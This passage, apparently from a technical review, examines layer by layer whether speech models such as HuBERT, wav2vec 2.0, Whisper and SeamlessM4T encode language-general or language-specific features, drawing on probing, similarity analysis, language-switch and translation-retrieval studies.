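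de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, used a non-speech baseline to study the order in which features develop. They trained six models on the same 831 hours of Dutch. Two were wav2vec 2.0 models, and four were versions of HuBERT, a design that learns to predict the category of each blanked-out stretch of audio. In the first version, the categories come from grouping similar spectral features. In the second, they come from grouping the output of layer 6 of a model of the first version.

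In every model except the second version of HuBERT, acoustic structure reached its final strength first, mostly within the first 10,000 of 100,000 training steps. Around that point, the models began to represent phones, syllables and words better than the non-speech baseline did. In the wav2vec 2.0 model, word classes followed at about 25,000 steps and sentence structure at about 50,000.

These models learn general acoustic features early in training and features of speech later, which fits the idea that the acoustic features are a common foundation. The study did not test whether this foundation depends on the language, because every speech model in it was trained on Dutch. It does show that the training objective affects which layers hold information about phones and words. In wav2vec 2.0 and the first version of HuBERT, this information fell off towards layer 12, while in the second version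 of HuBERT it stayed strong through the last layer.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without requiring the researcher to choose which information to measure in a layer, such as information about phones, as a probe does. The researcher plays the same recordings to both networks and, for one layer of the first, calculates how similar its outputs are for every pair of recordings. With 500 recordings, this gives 124,750 numbers. A layer of the second network gives another 124,750, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. The score is high if the pairs of recordings that produce similar outputs in one network also do so in the other, even if the networks' individual units don't correspond.

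In *How Familiar Does That Sound?*, Abdullah, Zaitova and colleagues (2021) applied a closely related measure, which runs from 0 to 1, to networks trained on Czech, Polish, Russian, Bulgarian, Brazilian Portuguese, French and German. Each network had two recurrent layers and turned a recording of a word into a single vector. The training sets were well matched. Each language had 42 speakers and about 32,000 spoken words, all from the same collection of read speech.

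When the networks were trained to spell out the phones of each word, the similarity between a language's own network and a foreign one ranged from 0.62, for Polish words in the German network, to 0.75, for Russian words in the Bulgarian one. The four Slavic languages formed a cluster. When the networks were trained only to place recordings of the same word close together and recordings of different words far apart, similarity fell to between 0.17 and 0.27.

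The training objective thus mattered far more than the choice of languages. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the second objective makes it harder for a network to learn abstract sound categories, leaving it more sensitive to differences between languages. Whether features are independent of the training language therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, and evidence from one kind of model may not apply to another. However, the scores measure the networks' final output, so they provide little evidence about the lower layers.

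### Traces of an earlier training language

The strongest evidence against the fourth reading in lower layers comes from *Lost but not erased*. Peter Plantinga, Charlotte Moore and their co-authors wanted to simulate what happens to children who are adopted abroad and lose contact with their first language. They trained encoder-decoder speech recognisers on one language, then switched abruptly to another, keeping all the weights. The recognisers had 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, and the training data included about 1,000 hours of speech for each language (English, French and German). The researchers kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up so that a shrinking rate would not artificially preserve old features.

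The main example is a network that trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had fallen to 25.9%, almost the same as with scrambled audio (25.4%), so by this measure it had lost its German. It ended up about as good at French as a network trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

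Representational similarity analysis on 500 German recordings gave a different result. Plantinga and his co-authors interpreted the scores using two reference points. The upper one was the similarity between two networks trained on the same language from different random weights, and the lower one was the similarity between a German-only network and a French-only network. In encoder layers 1 to 4, the switched network's similarity to the German-only network settled at 8.3% of the way from the lower point to the upper (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%) and did not fade as the French training continued. In layers 5 to 12, practically no trace of the German training remained.

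German and English are both Germanic, so some of this trace might come from features the two languages share. As a control, Plantinga and his co-authors trained networks on English and then French. These networks had never processed German, yet they also resembled the German-only network more than a French-only network did, by 6.3% (2.4% to 10.2%). The two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the similarity analysis cannot show that the trace is specific to German.

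Relearning distinguishes the two explanations better. When the networks then trained on German, the one that had begun with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only network and 12.8% fewer than the English-French control (both intervals are about ±2 points). These figures imply that early English training saved only about 2% of the steps, so nearly all of the benefit came from German itself.

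The control network complicates the interpretation of the similarity scores, because it had about three quarters of the German network's trace but only about an eighth of its head start in relearning. The scores therefore do not distinguish most of what speeds up relearning from a general Germanic influence.

### Swapping the lower layers

To find where the head start came from, Plantinga and his co-authors swapped encoder layers 1 to 4, 5 to 8 or 9 to 12 between the switched network and a French-only one. Because layers from different networks do not fit together, they first trained the edges of the transplanted block on French for 2,000 steps, with the rest of the network frozen. This addresses the damage from splitting that Yosinski and colleagues found. Any remaining damage should have affected both networks, since both received a transplant. They then trained the two networks on German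 and compared how quickly they learned.

Swapping layers 1 to 4 left the smallest gap between the networks, but the paper describes the size of that gap in different ways. According to the abstract, the head start "disappeared"; according to the introduction, the swap removed "a significant fraction" of it; and the results section describes the gap only as the smallest of the three. The safest conclusion is that layers 1 to 4 contributed more to the head start than the other encoder layers did. Some of the remaining head start may come from the decoder, which had also trained on German and was not part of the swap.

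The experiments cover three closely related languages and one network design, with only a few training runs per condition. Still, they show what the earlier comparisons could not, that two networks can be equally good at French and have lower layers that differ in a way that matters for German.

In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) also switched the training language, using HuBERT and recordings of adults talking to small children. Models trained first on Japanese or French and then on English for 120,000 steps never distinguished English phones as well as models trained only on English. More training on the first language tended to help, though, whichever language it was. So a first language can leave a lasting disadvantage, which the French scores in *Lost but not erased* do not show.

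The disadvantage may come from HuBERT's training method. For English speech, the models had to predict categories that came from a network trained only on Japanese or French, so features learned from those languages influenced the English training from the start. Koga and colleagues tested only layer 9 of 12, so their results don't show whether the lower layers differed.

Even a network's first layer can reflect the language it was trained on. Beguš, Zhou and Zhao (2023), in *Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem*, trained small networks to distinguish real English or Spanish syllables from artificial ones, then played the same syllable to all of them. In the first of five convolutional layers, the average activity peaked at different times in the English and Spanish networks. The researchers had seen a similar difference between the brain stems of English and Spanish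 speakers. The networks were trained on a narrow set of syllables, and each language came from a different collection of recordings, so the result may not extend to large speech recognisers.

### Whether the results conflict

Gubian and colleagues' results suggest that the lower layers are neutral, while *Lost but not erased*, by Plantinga and his co-authors, suggests that the first language persists there. Much of this disagreement comes from the use of different scales. Gubian and colleagues report plain accuracy, which differed little between their models in the lower layers. *Lost but not erased* also used phone probes and found that early German training helped most in layers 1 to 4, but it expressed this help as a share of the gap between the German-only and French-only networks. Where that gap is small, a tiny difference in accuracy can be a large share of it.

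The same applies to the similarity scores. Plantinga and his co-authors mention in describing their methods that the upper and lower reference points in the early layers were very close together for some pairs of languages. For those pairs, the early layers of networks trained on different languages resembled each other almost as much as those of networks trained on the same language. This is some of the most direct support for the fourth reading in lower layers, although the paper otherwise provides the best evidence against that reading.

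A lasting trace of German may even mean that the lower layers were useful for both languages. Training changes a weight only if the change reduces the error. If features learned from German already worked well for French, training on French would have changed them little, while the upper layers had to change because the words and spellings were different. In Caruana's terms, French has several good solutions, and starting from German led the network to one that also works for German.

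Even with this explanation, the strict version of the fourth reading is wrong. A network that began with German had an advantage over one that began with English, which would not have happened if German, English and French training all produced the same lower layers. The features are similar enough that lower layers trained on one language can be used for another, but they are not the same.

The trace also doesn't show what happens when languages train together. After the switch to French, the training did not reward the network for keeping German features or for finding features that suit both languages. In a shared-hidden-layer network or in Whisper, German and French both contribute to the gradient throughout training. Such a network might merge the two sets of features into a shared set, or keep some units for each language. The order of training cannot affect the outcome there, but the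 amount of speech in each language still can. The evidence for this is in XLS-R, where the closeness of the Catalan and Asturian sub-networks to the English one suggests such an effect.

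## Reading the language off each layer

On the third reading, the lower layers are language-invariant, meaning that the language being spoken cannot be identified from their output. Researchers test this by training a probe to identify the language from one layer's output, and they repeat the test at other layers. Most of the comparisons in the previous section used networks that had each learned one language, but researchers can also use a language probe on a network that learned many languages together.

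### How a language probe works

The researcher plays recordings in K languages to a network whose weights stay fixed, and saves the output of one layer. This output is a sequence of vectors, which most studies average into a single vector h per recording. A linear probe then computes softmax(Wh + b), with one output for each language, and training adjusts only W and b. If the languages are equally common in the recordings, random guessing is right 1/K of the time.

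The probes are deliberately simple. The audio contains all the evidence of which language is spoken, so a large classifier could identify the language from spectral features alone, and its success would reveal little about the layer. A linear probe succeeds only if a weighted sum of the layer's features can separate the languages.

A later encoder layer cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost, so a rise in accuracy from one layer to the next means only that the language has become easier to read. If the upper layers of a self-supervised model specialise in particular languages, its lower layers cannot be strictly language-invariant, because strictly invariant features would give the upper layers no information about the language. This constraint does not apply to a shared-hidden-layer network, because the engineer chooses the output layer for each language.

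### Why a probe can succeed

A probe can reach high accuracy using only one informative feature, so high accuracy does not show that a layer's other features are language-specific. In the earlier example of voicing, pitch and a recording offset, the offset alone was enough to identify the language, though neither output layer used it.

*Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models* (de Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh, 2026) applied three measures to a real model, a HuBERT model trained on 500 hours each of English and French, and also got very different results. A linear probe misidentified the language of fewer than 1% of recordings. An ABX test that used languages in place of phones had an error rate of 27.0%, with chance at 50%. A measure of how often neighbouring phone vectors come from the same language gave 0.51, where 0.5 means that the two languages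 are completely mixed.

Three published multilingual models, including XLSR-53, gave similar results. The language could be read almost perfectly from their vectors, but it had little influence on which vectors were close together. Each measure was reported only for the layer where it showed the language most clearly, so these results do not show how the mixing of languages changes with depth.

A language probe can also succeed by detecting differences between recordings rather than between languages. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained linear probes on the 32 encoder layers of Whisper large-v3, using only English speech. At layer 27, a probe distinguished clean recordings from noisy or otherwise difficult ones with 90.0% accuracy. At layer 22, another distinguished four English accents with 97.0% accuracy. *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR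 Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (2026) warns that its language probe may reflect such differences, because the recordings in its two languages came from different collections.

Averaging a sound detector's output over a whole recording also measures how often that sound occurs. This frequency gives the probe some clue to the language, even if the layer detects universal speech sounds perfectly. Probes that use one phone or one frame at a time get much less of this evidence, which may partly explain why the frame-level classifier of Hu, Sak and Liao was right only 62.2% of the time.

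### Where speech encoders reveal the language

In *SSHR*, Xue, Shao and colleagues (2023) probed a version of MMS with 24 Transformer layers. MMS is a self-supervised model trained on 491,000 hours of speech in 1,406 languages. On a benchmark of 143 languages, the language was easiest to identify from layers 8 to 12.

They measured phone information differently, by sorting each layer's vectors into clusters and calculating the mutual information between clusters c and phones p, Σ p(c, p) log [p(c, p) / (p(c) p(p))]. This is zero if knowing a vector's cluster doesn't help predict its phone. Mutual information was high in the middle and upper layers and fell in the last few.

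As the claim predicts, the language is less readable in the lowest layers than in the middle ones. But it becomes less readable again near the top, where the claim predicts it will be most readable. This decline is only weak evidence that the top layers are general, because information about phones declines there too. The probes of English and French wav2vec 2.0 models showed a similar loss near the top.

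Xue and colleagues also tested whether the language information helped the model recognise phones. They averaged one layer's output into a single vector and inserted it as an extra element in the sequence passed to the next layer, so that every later layer could use it. They trained the model on eight languages to output the language at that position, followed by the phones. The phone error rate was 6.7% for the ordinary model, 6.5% with a vector taken from layer 3, and 6.4% with one from layer 8. Training the model to output the language without adding the vector had almost no effect. The gain is small, but it suggests that access to language information can help a network recognise phones.

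In *Accidental Learners*, Bartley, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy peaked at a similar relative depth to the one Xue and colleagues reported. They trained an 18-layer self-supervised model on 23 European languages, cut it off after each layer in turn, froze what remained and trained a small classifier on top to identify the language. Accuracy was generally best when they cut a third to half of the way up, around layers 6 to 9. They call these lower layers, while Xue and colleagues use "middle layers" for a similar range, layers 8 to 12 of 24.

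The classifier also worked well on 14 languages that the model had not been trained on, including closely related pairs such as Hindi and Urdu. With random weights, accuracy hardly changed with depth, so the peak comes from training rather than the architecture.

A model of the same design trained only on English was less accurate, but its best layers were also between the lower third and the middle. Because this model was never trained on Bulgarian or Greek, the classifier must have distinguished these languages using features learned from English. Bartley and colleagues suggest that accuracy peaks where phones become most distinct, which would let a classifier use how often each sound occurs. If so, the classifier can identify the language partly because these layers have good phone features, which may be common to all languages.

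Experiments that retrain the layers are harder to interpret, because retraining can add information about language that the layers did not already contain. *Improved Language Identification Through Cross-Lingual Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) retrained XLSR, a 24-layer multilingual model, to identify 26 languages. Classifiers that used the output of layers 8 to 24 did much better than those that used layers 2 to 6. *XLS-R* (2021) reports that an English-only model retrained in this way misidentified 7.2% of recordings in 33 languages, compared with 5.7% for the multilingual XLS-R. A model can therefore learn most of what this task requires during retraining, without earlier multilingual training.

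### Language-selective units

Probes combine all the features in a layer, whereas Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026, *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*) looked for single units that respond to one language. They studied SeamlessM4T v2, which translates and transcribes both speech and text. For each unit, they ranked recordings by the unit's average output and measured how consistently recordings in one language ranked highest. They then examined where the 1,000 most selective units were.

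They also controlled for recording conditions better than most probing studies. A speech synthesiser read sentences in German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese in a single voice, so a probe could not identify the language from the speaker or the microphone. The synthesiser made occasional pronunciation errors in Mandarin, and it may have left other traces that differ between languages.

In the speech encoder, whose 24 layers are numbered 0 to 23, the units most selective for German were concentrated in layers 4 to 10. In the text encoder, most were in the first layer, where the spelling already identifies the language. The speech result fits a weak version of the claim, since the first few layers contain fewer of these units. But these units are still concentrated in the lower half of the encoder, where the claim implies features should be shared across languages.

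### Models of one language and models of two

If features common to all languages can reveal which language is being spoken, training on several languages might add nothing. De Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations*. They used contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to distinguish the true continuation of a recording from distractors. They trained one model on English, one on French and one on both, each with 3,200 hours of audiobooks, and matched the speakers and genres.

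They averaged the 256 output features over each phone and trained a linear probe to tell English from French. They repeated this with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights, so that it would use fewer features. The table gives error rates in per cent, where chance is 50%, with the number of features used in brackets.

| Penalty on the probe | English model | French model | Bilingual model |
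|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 (256) | 20.8 (256) | 8.2 (256) |
| Moderate | 27.7 (53) | 26.6 (45) | 12.0 (22) |
| Strong | 49.4 (0) | 39.7 (1) | 13.2 (1) |

Features from both single-language models predicted the language far better than chance, but only when many were combined, each contributing a little. In the bilingual model, a single feature identified the language of 86.8% of phones. Bilingual training had therefore produced a feature that largely separates the two languages, beyond preserving differences in the audio, even though the model received no language labels.

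This is clear evidence against the third reading for the model's output. It does not show that the other 255 features are language-specific, and a simple probe for broad classes of phone worked slightly better on the bilingual model than on the others. But sharing did make phones harder to tell apart after the researchers grouped the features into 50 clusters. The bilingual model then confused phones in 25.3% of ABX comparisons, against 17.2% and 19.5% for the single-language models. The researchers probed only the output, so the study does not show which layer the language feature arises in.

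### Whisper's decoder

The best-known layer-by-layer result for Whisper seems to contradict the claim directly. In *Adapting Where It Matters*, Xiao, Holden and Dang (2026) trained linear probes on Whisper large-v2 to distinguish English, Turkish, Russian, German and Chinese. Accuracy was close to 100% in layers 1 to 5, fell to about 93% near layer 17, and returned to nearly 100% in layers 28 to 32. For ten languages that Whisper had not been trained on, accuracy was lower but followed a similar curve. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the early and late layers are language-specific, while the middle layers are "language-agnostic".

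However, all 32 of these layers are in the decoder. Audio passes through 32 encoder layers before it reaches the decoder, so decoder layer 1 is the 33rd of the model's 64 layers. Xiao and colleagues did not probe the encoder, so their result does not apply to the layers nearest the audio.

The high accuracy in the early decoder layers may also have a trivial cause, because the decoder's input includes a language marker, followed by the text produced so far. Xiao and colleagues averaged the decoder's output over the full sequence and do not say whether they excluded the marker's position. If they included it, the average at layer 1 would contain a vector that differs between languages by design.

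Leaving out that position would not fully solve the problem. Self-attention can copy information from the marker to other positions as early as the first layer, and the transcript also identifies the language, most obviously when it is in Chinese characters or Cyrillic letters. A better control would give every recording the same language marker and probe the decoder before it produces any text. In the last layers, high accuracy is almost inevitable, because those layers have to predict the next piece of text in a particular language.

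The drop in the probe's accuracy at the middle layers is also small, from 100% to 93%. Language-invariant features would reduce accuracy to chance, which is 20% with five languages, so the observed drop is less than a tenth of what they would produce. The middle layers may contain more features that the languages share, but the probe does not show this.

Xiao and colleagues used the curve to design a method for adapting Whisper's decoder to new languages. Like the language experts described earlier, the method adds a correction BA to each frozen weight matrix. The rank of the correction (the number of columns in B) limits how much it can change the layer. The rank falls from 32 at decoder layer 1 to 8 at layer 9, stays there until layer 22, and returns to 32 at layer 32. In the middle layers, the matrix A also stays frozen. Its starting values come from the directions in which the original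 weights have the least effect, so the correction should interfere less with what the layer already does.

This method had an average WER of 39.73% on 18 languages and trained 14.9 million weights. The standard method, with rank 64 in every layer, had an average WER of 39.71% and trained 68.2 million. That is a useful reduction, but the methods differ in the total amount of adaptation as well as its distribution over the layers.

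Other comparisons in the paper are more informative about depth. Replacing the uneven distribution with the same rank in every layer raised the average WER on ten new languages by about half a point, from 43.20% to 43.67%. But allowing A to change in the middle layers lowered the WER to 42.98%, which suggests that those layers also benefit from adapting to the new language. Xiao and colleagues did not try the opposite distribution, with most of the capacity in the middle, so the results do not show that the early and late layers need more adaptation because they are more language-specific.

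The study of SeamlessM4T provides stronger evidence that a decoder uses language information, because Nakai and colleagues set the selective units to values typical of another language while the model transcribed speech. When they steered Chinese transcription towards German, using units identified at the eleventh piece of text, 95.6% of the output was in Latin script, compared with about 0.5% when they changed randomly chosen units. The intervention was crude, and half of the transcripts they checked by hand degenerated into repetition.

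The location of these units also varied. When the decoder produced its first piece of text, the units most selective for the input language were mainly in the self-attention parts of its layers. By the eleventh piece, they were mainly in the parts that draw on the encoder. In Qwen2-Audio, which has a different design, they stayed in the later layers throughout. Averaging each layer's accuracy over a whole transcript can hide such changes.

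### Training against a language classifier

If shared layers do not become language-invariant by themselves, engineers can train them to. The usual method attaches a language classifier to one of the shared layers. Let θ stand for the shared weights, φ for the classifier's weights, L for the recognition loss and D for the classifier's loss. Each training step makes two changes, with step size η:

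- φ ← φ − η ∂D/∂φ, which makes the classifier better at naming the language.
- θ ← θ − η (∂L/∂θ − λ ∂D/∂θ), which improves recognition while making the classifier's task harder.

The minus sign in front of λ reverses the language classifier's gradient. In the toy example, the classifier would give the recording offset a large weight, and the reversed gradient would push the shared layers to shrink that offset. λ controls how much recognition accuracy can be lost in making the language harder to identify.

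In *Massively Multilingual Adversarial Speech Recognition* (2019), Adams, Wiesner and colleagues applied this method to recognisers trained on Bible readings in up to 100 languages. The classifier used the average output of layer 3 of a 4-layer encoder. In one experiment, they trained the donor network on six Quechuan languages and six languages written in Cyrillic script, then trained it further on a new language. They also trained some versions to predict phonemes, to make the features depend less on spelling. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

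| New language | From scratch | Ordinary donor | With language classifier | With phoneme prediction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 40.6 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| South Bolivian Quechua | 14.8 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Indonesian | 14.9 | 15.8 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 14.7 |

By itself, the language classifier improved results for two of the three languages and made them slightly worse for Aymara. Combining it with the other addition worked at least as well as using either alone. However, the combination slightly raised the average WER when the donor had trained only on the Quechuan languages or only on the Cyrillic group. Hiding the language seems to help most when the training languages are very different. With about 100 training languages, the combination lowered the WER on nine new languages by an average of 2.9% relative.

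In the Bible readings, most languages had only a few speakers, and many recordings included music and sound effects. The classifier could therefore identify a language by its narrator or its music, so part of the reversed gradient's benefit may have come from suppressing those differences rather than differences between languages.

In *Improved Self-Supervised Multilingual Speech Representation Learning Combined with Auxiliary Language Information*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2022) added a language classifier at different depths of a 16-layer model during its self-supervised training on 16 languages, then trained the model to recognise speech. The average word error rate was 25.77% without the classifier, 24.83% with it at the input to layer 1, 24.66% after layer 4, 24.97% after layer 8, and 25.16% after layer 16.

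Ding and colleagues had expected the classifier to work best at the lower layers, because they believed that information about the language, like information about the speaker, is concentrated there. The results agree with this, but the positions differ by only half a point, and three languages (Armenian, Azerbaijani and Finnish) account for about three quarters of the improvement at layer 4. With the classifier at layer 16, making the penalty ten times stronger raised the WER to 25.98%, slightly worse than with no classifier.

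In the same study, giving the model the identity of the language worked about as well as hiding it. Adding a language vector at the input to the 16 layers lowered the WER to 24.88%. Using some language-specific weights at the same point lowered it to 22.09%, more than three times the improvement from the classifier. Finnish accounts for over two fifths of that gain, and Ding and colleagues warn that the training and test recordings may differ considerably for some languages. Even so, a large benefit from language-specific weights so near the audio is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lowest layers already suit every language.

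These experiments show that sharing layers does not make them language-invariant. If it did, the classifier would do no better than chance, and its gradient would have nothing consistent to remove. The penalty does not guarantee invariance either, since the classifier still reached 48.8% accuracy on the network of Hu, Sak and Liao. But the small gains from the penalty suggest that the remaining language information does little harm to recognition.

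Some of this language information may be useful. In their English and French HuBERT experiments, de Seyssel and colleagues added a classifier at layer 6 of 12 and trained the model to make the language easy to identify, the opposite of adversarial training. They used the classifier only when training the first version of HuBERT. That version's features supplied the categories for training the second, which they then tested.

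The language ABX error fell from 27.0% to 5.2%, while phones from the two languages stayed almost as mixed as before. The error rate for telling phones apart fell from 11.6% to 10.4%, slightly better than the 10.8% of single-language models trained on the same total amount of speech. Accuracy at telling real words from invented ones rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, though the single-language models reached 58.5%.

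A control with shuffled language labels lowered the phone error rate to 11.1%, so some of the phonetic gain may have come from the extra training objective rather than from information about the language. But shuffled labels did not improve accuracy on words. Timing also mattered, because when de Seyssel and colleagues used the classifier while training the second version, the phones of the two languages became more separated and the phone error rate did not improve. This fits their explanation that a network benefits from distinguishing its languages as long as it still shares features between them.

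## Whether upper layers separate languages or align them

The second half of the claim is that upper layers specialise in particular languages. A language probe can succeed with only a few features, so a better test is to compare recordings with the same meaning in different languages. Their vectors should become less alike towards the output if the upper layers separate languages, but should end up similar, even though the recordings sound different, if the upper layers align them.

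Researchers have found that upper layers separate languages in some models and align them in others, and much of the difference seems to come from the training task. Training on translation tends to align languages in the upper encoder layers. Training on transcription makes meaning easier to extract from the features, but the way they encode it depends more on the language.

### Retrieving spoken translations

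In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper large-v2 on recordings of 426 sentences from the FLEURS dataset, each read aloud in English, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. For each recording in one language, they picked the most similar of the 426 recordings in another language and counted how often it was the translation. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

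Whisper's encoder produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, so the two recordings are sequences of different lengths. Ma and colleagues compared them with a measure they call SeqSim, which pairs each vector with its closest match in the other recording. With X and Y as the two sequences, and every vector scaled to length 1,

R = (1/|X|) Σₓ max_y (x · y),

P = (1/|Y|) Σ_y maxₓ (x · y),

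SeqSim = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose that X has two vectors and Y has three, with these similarities:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Best match | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |

R is the average of the last column, 0.80, and P is the average of the bottom row, 0.67, so SeqSim is 0.73. The vector y₂ lowers the score because it has no good match in X. The order of the vectors doesn't affect the score, which suits translation because word order changes between languages.

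English recordings were matched to the right French recording 80.0% of the time and to the right Chinese recording 46.2% of the time. Even the worst of the 20 combinations, Japanese to German, reached 16.4%. The last encoder layer gave the best results, and the lower layers did far worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect from upper layers if the claim were true. It agrees with the earlier finding that the features of different languages in Whisper's encoder grow more similar through to the last layer.

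The choice of measure greatly affects the results. When Ma and colleagues averaged each recording into a single vector, as many probing studies do, English-to-French retrieval fell from 80.0% to 28.2%.

Whisper's decoder can use this alignment. Ma and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder to translate English speech into Chinese text. Translation into Chinese also improved for languages not included in this training. BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose from 15.7 to 23.0 for French, from 16.8 to 24.0 for German and from 15.9 to 19.2 for Japanese.

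Retrieval does not test whether features are language-invariant. All the candidates in a search share a language, so a component that marks every German vector as German changes all their scores by similar amounts and hardly affects which one ranks first. A probe can therefore still identify the language from a layer that aligns translations almost perfectly.

### Sound-alike words and translation training

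Some translations are easy to match by sound. An English sentence about taking a boda-boda (a motorcycle taxi) around Goma for 500 Congolese francs shares several words with its Italian version, and even the Chinese version contains "boda-boda" and a similar-sounding name for the city. An encoder that represented only sound could match many such pairs.

In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) removed these clues. They paired English, French and German with Chinese and Japanese, so that few words would have a common origin. They then discarded sentences with proper nouns and, in pairs with Japanese, sentences containing the script used mostly for loanwords. Speakers of the five languages checked the rest and removed sentences with similar-sounding units of measurement. This left between 67 and 108 sentences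 per language pair. Because a search among fewer candidates is easier, they also drew random samples of the same size from the full collection for comparison.

Whisper's accuracy dropped without the sound-alike words but stayed well above chance in the final layers. The earlier results therefore partly reflected shared names and loanwords, but the encoder's final layers also match sentences by meaning.

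Whisper was trained both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, and either task might produce this alignment. To separate their effects, Shim and colleagues compared two open models of similar size and design. OWSM v3.1 Small was trained on both tasks, while a "low-restriction" version was not trained on translation. OWSM v3.1 Small matched translations more accurately, especially in its final layers. The low-restriction version matched them only weakly, though it ranked the right sentence among its ten best candidates more often than chance. Shim and colleagues do not report how much speech each model was trained on, so a difference in the amount of data may account for part of the gap.

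The effect of the translation task makes sense because the decoder can more easily produce the same English sentence from French, German and Japanese speech if the encoder gives it similar vectors for all three. In transcription, the decoder produces different words for each language, so there is less pressure towards common features.

### Leaving the encoder early

If the top layers mainly add meaning, lower layers might work better for languages the model does not support. Researchers can test this with early exit, which gives the decoder the output of an intermediate encoder layer instead of the last one and needs no further training. The transcript is Dec(f(Enc(w)ᵢ)), where Enc(w)ᵢ is the output of encoder layer i for recording w, and f is the normalisation the model usually applies before decoding.

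*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) used early exit to follow how a transcript develops in Whisper medium, which has 24 encoder layers. For one English sentence, layers 1 to 7 produced no text, and layers 8 to 14 produced unrelated words and phrases. Layer 15 gave "turning off gadgets that are not news can save a lot of energy", and from layer 21 the transcript was correct, with "in use" in place of "news". Across nine languages, the information needed for transcription appeared in earlier layers than that needed for translation.

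A low layer may contain the relevant information even when decoding it produces empty output. The decoder was trained only on the last layer's output, and Langedijk and colleagues warn that lower layers may represent the same features in a form it cannot use. Early exit can therefore understate what lower layers represent, but it is unlikely to overstate it.

Shim and colleagues applied it to seven languages that Whisper large-v2 does not support. For each language they chose the best layer from 24 to 32 on one set of recordings and measured the error rate on another. The table gives character error rates in per cent.

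| Language | Chosen layer (of 32) | At the chosen layer | At layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz | 24 | 100.5 | 138.2 |
| Irish | 31 | 79.2 | 85.5 |
| Javanese | 29 | 36.1 | 41.3 |
| Cebuano | 29 | 17.6 | 19.2 |
| Kabuverdianu | 29 | 34.4 | 35.1 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 32 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Asturian | 32 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

Exiting the model before its last few layers lowered both character and word error rates for the first five languages. Kyrgyz improved the most but is the least informative, because a transcript with a character error rate of 100.5% is useless, and the improvement probably means only that the model inserted fewer invented words. The Irish transcripts are nearly as bad. The evidence that the last few layers can hinder transcription of a new language therefore comes from Javanese, Cebuano and Kabuverdianu, where error rates fell by between one and five points.

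The result also concerns only the top quarter of the encoder. Layer 29 of 32 is still an upper layer, so the experiment does not show that unfamiliar languages need low-level features. Shim and colleagues did not report the same test on languages that Whisper supports, so it is unclear whether the last three layers hurt unfamiliar languages in particular.

### How upper layers can do both

Kabuverdianu, a creole of Cape Verde related to Portuguese, suggests how Whisper's last layers can align languages best yet work less well for some new languages. When Ma and colleagues set Whisper to transcribe Kabuverdianu as Portuguese, it got 89.5% of the words wrong. Yet the last encoder layer matched Kabuverdianu recordings to their English translations 85.4% of the time, and Whisper's translations into English had a BLEU score of 32.6, not far below the 35.1 for French.

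The last layers probably place Kabuverdianu speech close to Portuguese speech with the same meaning. That is nearly enough for translation, but transcription also requires knowing exactly which sounds the speaker made. The Javanese transcripts fit this explanation, since Whisper produced many Indonesian words from the output of layer 32 but stayed closer to the Javanese pronunciation with layer 29.

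On this account, the upper layers specialise in the vocabulary of the languages they were trained on but do not separate those languages from one another. Specialising in vocabulary limits how well the layers transfer to a new language, while separating the languages would reduce the alignment between them. Calling upper layers "language-specific" conflates the two. The explanation remains tentative because no experiment has yet measured both effects, layer by layer, for the same languages.

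A pruning experiment also suggests that Whisper's languages share much of its encoder. *Six Layers Less* (2026) describes removing layers from the encoder of Whisper large-v3-turbo, then training the shortened encoder to reproduce the original's internal features on English audio alone. Accuracy recovered in every language tested, and most in Danish, where pruning had badly reduced it. Training on English presumably helped Danish because much of what the encoder had lost was useful for both languages. Part of the damage may also have come from separating layers that had trained together, as Yosinski and colleagues found in image networks, and English would be enough to repair that too.

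### Canonical correlation in a translation model

Not every translation model shows rising alignment. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deep Understanding of Multilingual End-to-End Speech Translation*, studied a model trained to translate between English and 21 other languages, with 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers. They measured similarity with singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which works in four steps:

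1. Collect pairs of recordings with the same meaning in two languages, and average each recording's vectors over time at one layer.
2. For each language, keep the directions that account for 99% of the variation between recordings.
3. Find a weighted sum of the first language's features and a weighted sum of the second's that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the pairs. Record their correlation ρ₁, then repeat with new, uncorrelated sums to get ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on.
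4. Average the correlations, so that the score is (1/m) Σᵢ ρᵢ, where m is the number of directions in the smaller set.

The mean score over all pairs of languages fell from 0.89 at the first encoder layer to 0.86 at the last. All pairs had similar scores at the first layer, but by the last, Romance languages resembled one another more than they resembled other languages, and so did Germanic languages. Sun and colleagues conclude that languages use more language-specific parameters in deeper encoder layers, as expected if the claim is true.

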